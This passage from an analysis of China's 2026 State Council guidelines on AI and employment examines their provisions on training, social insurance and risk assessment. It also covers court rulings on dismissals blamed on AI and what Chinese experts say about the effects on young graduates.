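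| Sudden job loss | Advance notice, buffer period, risk assessment | Almost none |
| Weak safety net | Unemployment benefits, pensions and injury cover | Small |
| Missing data | A special survey, shared data, research centres | Indirect |

To create jobs, the State Council wants the eastern provinces to develop the core AI industry and the central and western provinces to take on data labelling and making smart devices. It offers start-up support, money from government investment funds, and loans meant for firms that keep or add staff. Spreading jobs across regions suits graduates, who increasingly start work in smaller cities. But even fast growth in AI jobs would absorb only a small share of one year's graduates. Loans also help most when a firm has customers but lacks cash, and many firms in 2026 probably lacked customers.

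The provisions on education address mismatch. Universities are to adjust their subjects faster and offer more AI micro-majors, short groups of courses taken alongside a main degree. Company engineers are to teach, and students are to spend time in firms. A four-year degree that opens in autumn 2027 will produce its first graduates in 2031, but a micro-major could help someone already in their third year. Colleges risk training people for jobs that were in demand a year earlier, as may have happened with algorithm engineers.

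The State Council hopes to limit displacement by having firms introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also wants officials to carefully manage the scope, strength and pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries, but it does not define "labour-intensive". If officials take the term to mean textile mills and assembly plants, this caution will mostly protect factory workers, while language models do more of the desk work that graduates apply for. Officials could also read the term more broadly, since call centres are labour-intensive too.

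The strictest new instruction requires officials to assess employment risk during their review of an AI project if they control market access in that field and the project could cause a large employment shock. A city deciding whether to license driverless taxis would probably have to consider its taxi drivers. For other projects, officials can decide according to local conditions. An accounting firm needs no permit to buy an AI agent, so nobody would review its decision to stop advertising trainee posts.

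The guidelines say companies that introduce AI on a large scale should tell affected employees in advance and help them retrain or move to another post. The State Council sets no minimum length for this buffer period and does not say who would pay wages during it.

The provisions on social insurance do little for someone who has never had a job. Workers displaced by AI should receive career advice, training and any unemployment benefits they qualify for, but under the Social Insurance Law a claimant must normally have contributed for at least a year. The State Council encourages flexible workers to join the urban employees' pension scheme and wants to expand a trial of work-injury cover, but neither provides an income to a courier who loses their work.

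The plans for better data could be the most useful part of the guidelines. A planned survey is to track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how skill requirements change. Government bodies are also to share data on AI industries and employment. If the survey records how many people without experience firms hired before and after they adopted AI, it will measure actual hiring, which job advertisements can't. The State Council has not committed to publishing the results.

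### Ideas from the employment-first plan

Much of this came from the employment-first plan, which the State Council released on 17 June 2026 (Zou, 2026, *China to streamline its employment structure*). The plan and the guidelines contain the same sentence about using the benefits of AI to protect employment and improve people's lives. They also list the same four models for start-ups, based on research results, industrial development, vocational skills and people's everyday needs.

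Other ideas became more specific between June and October. In June the State Council wanted officials to assess how major policies and projects would affect employment, and to be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce it. The October guidelines apply this assessment to AI projects. The June plan also called for research into AI's effect on jobs and a system to warn of the risks. The guidelines develop these into the survey, the research centres and an emergency plan for large-scale unemployment.

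Some of the guidelines' content dates back to the 2025 AI Plus document, which favoured AI agents for dangerous and understaffed jobs and called for stronger assessment of employment risks and more training in AI skills, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. The clearest additions in October were the buffer period, the link between risk assessment and market access, and the explicit caution about AI in labour-intensive industries. Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* reported that the June plan had already made stable employment in those industries a priority, but the plan had not connected this with the pace of AI adoption.

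The employment-first plan has far more for young people than the guidelines do. Lexis China's *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* lists jobs for graduates and other young people as one of the plan's nine key tasks. Government bodies and state-owned enterprises are to keep graduate recruitment stable. One programme is to create a million trainee posts in technology, technical work and management, and another is to train a million young people for manufacturing, services and new occupations. Registered unemployed young people are to receive job placements and personal help.

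A million trainee posts would be enough for about a tenth of one year's graduate job seekers. A traineeship is temporary, but it can give someone the year of experience that many employers now ask for.

### Court rulings on dismissals blamed on AI

Chinese workers already had some protection before the guidelines. Most of the disputes concern Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It allows an employer to dismiss someone with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. A worker dismissed lawfully on this ground receives severance based on years of service, and Article 87 doubles that amount if the dismissal was unlawful.

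In late 2025 Beijing's human resources bureau published a case in which a company dismissed a worker, saying AI had replaced the job. An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful. According to *Workers' Daily*'s *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), the panel reasoned that the company was passing the normal risk of technical change on to the worker.

The most widely reported case came from Hangzhou. Zhou, 35, had worked at a financial technology company since 2022, checking and correcting an AI model's conversations with users. As the model improved, the company decided it no longer needed people for this work. It offered Zhou an ordinary post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him in January 2025, according to *Zhejiang Daily*'s *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled for Zhou on appeal in April 2026. It treated the upgrade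 as the company's own decision, not an event beyond its control, and awarded him 261,695 yuan, according to 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026).

A Guangzhou case gives the fullest legal test. A technology company abolished the post of Wei, a graphic designer with more than three years' service, and argued that AI could do the work. The company paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice, and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled the appeal, explained in *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？法官详解* (*Workers' Daily*, 2026) that replacement by AI could sometimes count as a major change in objective circumstances. The replacement would have to be irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The job's function would also have to have disappeared for good, with no way to continue the contract through training or a transfer.

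Wei's employer failed this test because it had created a new design post during the same reorganisation, so it evidently still needed designers. It said it had offered Wei that post in conversation, but it could prove only that they had negotiated severance pay.

On 21 November 2026, a month after the guidelines came out, the Yantai news site Shuimu reported a similar ruling in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026). A company had abolished the post of Kang, a cashier employed since 2015, because of a new automated finance system. Its documents recorded a decision to reorganise but did not prove that the system had made the post unnecessary, and other people still worked in the finance department. The company had also judged Kang unsuitable for its vacancies before the talks began, and its own trade union had objected to the dismissal. The court relied on the Labour Contract Law, and Kang received a further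 78,000 yuan.

A restaurant's software started a waiter's dismissal when his safety score fell below zero. A Suzhou court ruled that a scoring system cannot replace the employer's duty to check the facts and hear the employee, and awarded the waiter about 27,000 yuan, according to *Workers' Daily*'s *AI工作“搭子”来了，劳动保护规则如何更新？* (2026).

These rulings do not ban companies from replacing people with AI. Article 41 of the same law allows collective layoffs after a "major technological innovation". Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues that AI replacement belongs under Article 41, not Article 40. An employer can use Article 41 only when cutting at least 20 people or 10% of its staff. It must first try changing their contracts, consult the union or the workforce, and report its plan to the labour authorities. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, told *Workers'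 Daily* that few companies had used Article 41 for AI layoffs because of unclear standards, strict procedures and high costs.

A company that replaces one employee therefore has to find that person other work, agree on a payment or risk a lawsuit. The company can afford that risk. For someone with five years' service on 10,000 yuan a month, severance is 50,000 yuan and compensation for unlawful dismissal is 100,000. If software does all of the employee's work, the company saves the larger sum in wages in ten months, before counting the cost of the software.

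There are also few cases. *Zhejiang Daily* found 12 AI replacement disputes in the national database of judgments. That is surely an undercount, because courts do not publish every judgment and many workers settle. Wu Bowen, a judge in Beijing, said AI cases were still a small share of labour disputes but growing quickly. Labour disputes of all kinds in Hangzhou's courts rose by 61.68% in 2025, so the city's AI cases are part of a much wider increase.

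### Do the provisions reach new entrants?

If AI affects employment mainly through a hiring freeze, as Zhang Dandan argued, advance notice and the Hangzhou ruling protect existing employees rather than jobless graduates, who have no contract for an employer to break. These protections may even leave fewer vacancies for graduates, because both the State Council and the courts want employers to move displaced staff into other posts.

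Suppose 80 people leave a firm of 1,000 in a year, and with AI the firm needs only 940 employees. AI has also taken over the work of 30 of the employees who remain. The firm could dismiss those 30 and hire 50 people from outside, or move the 30 into vacant posts and hire only 20.

| The firm's choice | Leave by choice | Dismissed | Hired from outside | Final headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss and recruit | 80 | 30 | 50 | 940 |
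| Transfer and recruit | 80 | 0 | 20 | 940 |

Transfers leave outside applicants with 30 fewer openings at this firm. But if the firm had dismissed those 30 workers instead, they would have applied for jobs elsewhere with more experience than new graduates have. If each had taken a job that a graduate would otherwise have got, graduates as a group would have been no better off. Transfers leave graduates worse off mainly when the firm would have preferred to fill those posts with beginners, or when the dismissed workers would have retired or remained unemployed.

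Stronger protection could also discourage employers from hiring at all, but the amounts involved suggest the effect would be weak. If an employer expects AI to replace one in ten recruits after three years, dismissing those recruits unlawfully adds three months' pay for each one dismissed. That averages 0.3 months' pay per recruit hired, or less than 1% of three years' pay. Compensation also rises with years of service, so dismissing a recent graduate is cheap compared with dismissing someone like Kang.

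A bigger risk is that employers offer beginners internships, agency work or short contracts instead of regular jobs. Li Qiang, a vice president of the recruitment company Zhaopin, told *Zhejiang Daily* that companies might eventually keep full-time staff for only about 40% of posts. There is no evidence yet that the AI rulings have led firms to replace regular jobs in this way, and 12 known disputes have probably not changed many recruitment plans. A compulsory buffer period might have that effect, especially if it applied only to regular employees.

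Courses and training reach young people most directly, but they help only if an employer has a vacancy. The State Council also wants to upgrade the national job platform for university students and crack down on fake vacancies and discrimination by recruitment software. Yu Yue gave the example of CV-screening software that learns from biased past decisions and repeats the bias. Rules against this could make hiring fairer without increasing the number of people hired.

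On 15 October, eight days before the guidelines were published, an editorial in Yicai argued that the stronger AI became, the more important it was to protect the start of young people's careers, and that schools, companies and employment policy all needed to adapt. The guidelines do more about schools than about companies. They include no payments to firms specifically for hiring beginners and no target for entry-level vacancies.

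### Reactions from Chinese experts

Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, welcomed the guidelines as a forward-looking attempt to prevent a huge short-term shock. Zhang wrote in *Beijing Daily* (2026) that the internet was valuable mainly for connecting people, whereas AI's distinctive ability is to replace them. Zhang argues that workers can adapt if change is gradual, and that China can manage the transition because the state can influence its pace and tourism, culture and modern services are creating jobs. The argument about pace is reasonable, but whether the new service jobs will suit the accountants and designers who need them is less certain.

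According to Yicai Global, Wei Qijia, a researcher at the National Information Center, a government research body, wants policymakers neither to exaggerate AI's effect on jobs nor to avoid the problem, and suggests regulating job displacement that brings no matching benefit to society. An example might be a telephone system that saves a company wages but makes its customers wait longer. This aim would be more precise than caution in labour-intensive industries, but officials would have to judge which uses of AI brought enough benefit to justify the jobs lost. In the same article, Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University called for a basic safety net that gives workers a stable income during the transition.

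Cai Fang has argued for much larger changes. In the 2024 essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai described large-scale job losses as almost inevitable. Countries and companies believe they must not lose the AI race, so they will keep investing. AI is expensive, and the obvious way to earn a return is to sell it as a means of producing more with fewer workers. Cai also doubted that new jobs would help the people who lost old ones, since the new jobs usually go to others with different skills, often from a later generation.

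Cai's remedies included a Chinese welfare state with universal benefits, free education from about age three, and reform of household registration so that migrants' children can live with their parents. By 2026 his forecast for overall employment was more cautious, but he told *Zhejiang Daily* that the basic skills young people use to enter a profession were losing value quickly.

The guidelines adopt part of this programme. Their support for service jobs fits Cai's advice to develop services where demand is strong and productivity is hard to raise. Their social insurance measures fall well short of universal benefits. Even the June plan went further, proposing wider unemployment insurance coverage.

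### AI Plus and weak demand

Open criticism of the guidelines is hard to find in the Chinese press, but there are two serious objections to them, one about AI Plus and the other about demand.

The first task in the guidelines is to deepen AI Plus, and the sixth is to slow the displacement of workers by AI. Local officials have numerical targets only for the first. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, issued on 31 July 2026, sets targets of more than 90% for the use of new AI devices and agents by 2030 and more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core intelligent-economy industries. The guidelines set no target for jobs.

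AI adoption may already be too fast for officials to manage carefully. The share of Chinese industrial companies using large models or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to a report on internet development cited by *Zhejiang Daily*. The ministry's figure for all kinds of AI is just over 30%, so the two figures must cover different groups of firms. But even a much smaller rise would leave officials little time to assess each use.

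Supporters of AI Plus can reply that slower adoption also harms employment. A manufacturer that falls behind foreign rivals may lose orders and cut more jobs than AI would have. This is a good argument for letting exporters automate, but a weaker one for letting a bank replace its trainees, because a bank serving customers in China faces little foreign competition.

The objection about demand is that training does not give firms a reason to open more jobs. It follows from the view of economists like Xing that weak domestic spending is a main cause of youth unemployment. The guidelines address demand only briefly, in the fifth task, which promotes new kinds of spending on services as a way to create jobs.

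However, a stimulus programme wouldn't normally belong in a document about AI, and the State Council was working separately to raise domestic demand. At a meeting reported on 29 September, it discussed new measures and encouraged some local governments to try them first. The stronger criticism is that these efforts had not yet produced results, since investment and retail sales were still weak in October.

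No province or ministry appears to have issued detailed rules for carrying out the guidelines by early December 2026, six weeks after their publication. The nearest measure for a single industry is a plan for AI in software, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published on 11 September, before the guidelines. Yicai presented the plan as promoting "employment-friendly" development. The ministry hopes that new businesses such as agent software will create jobs.
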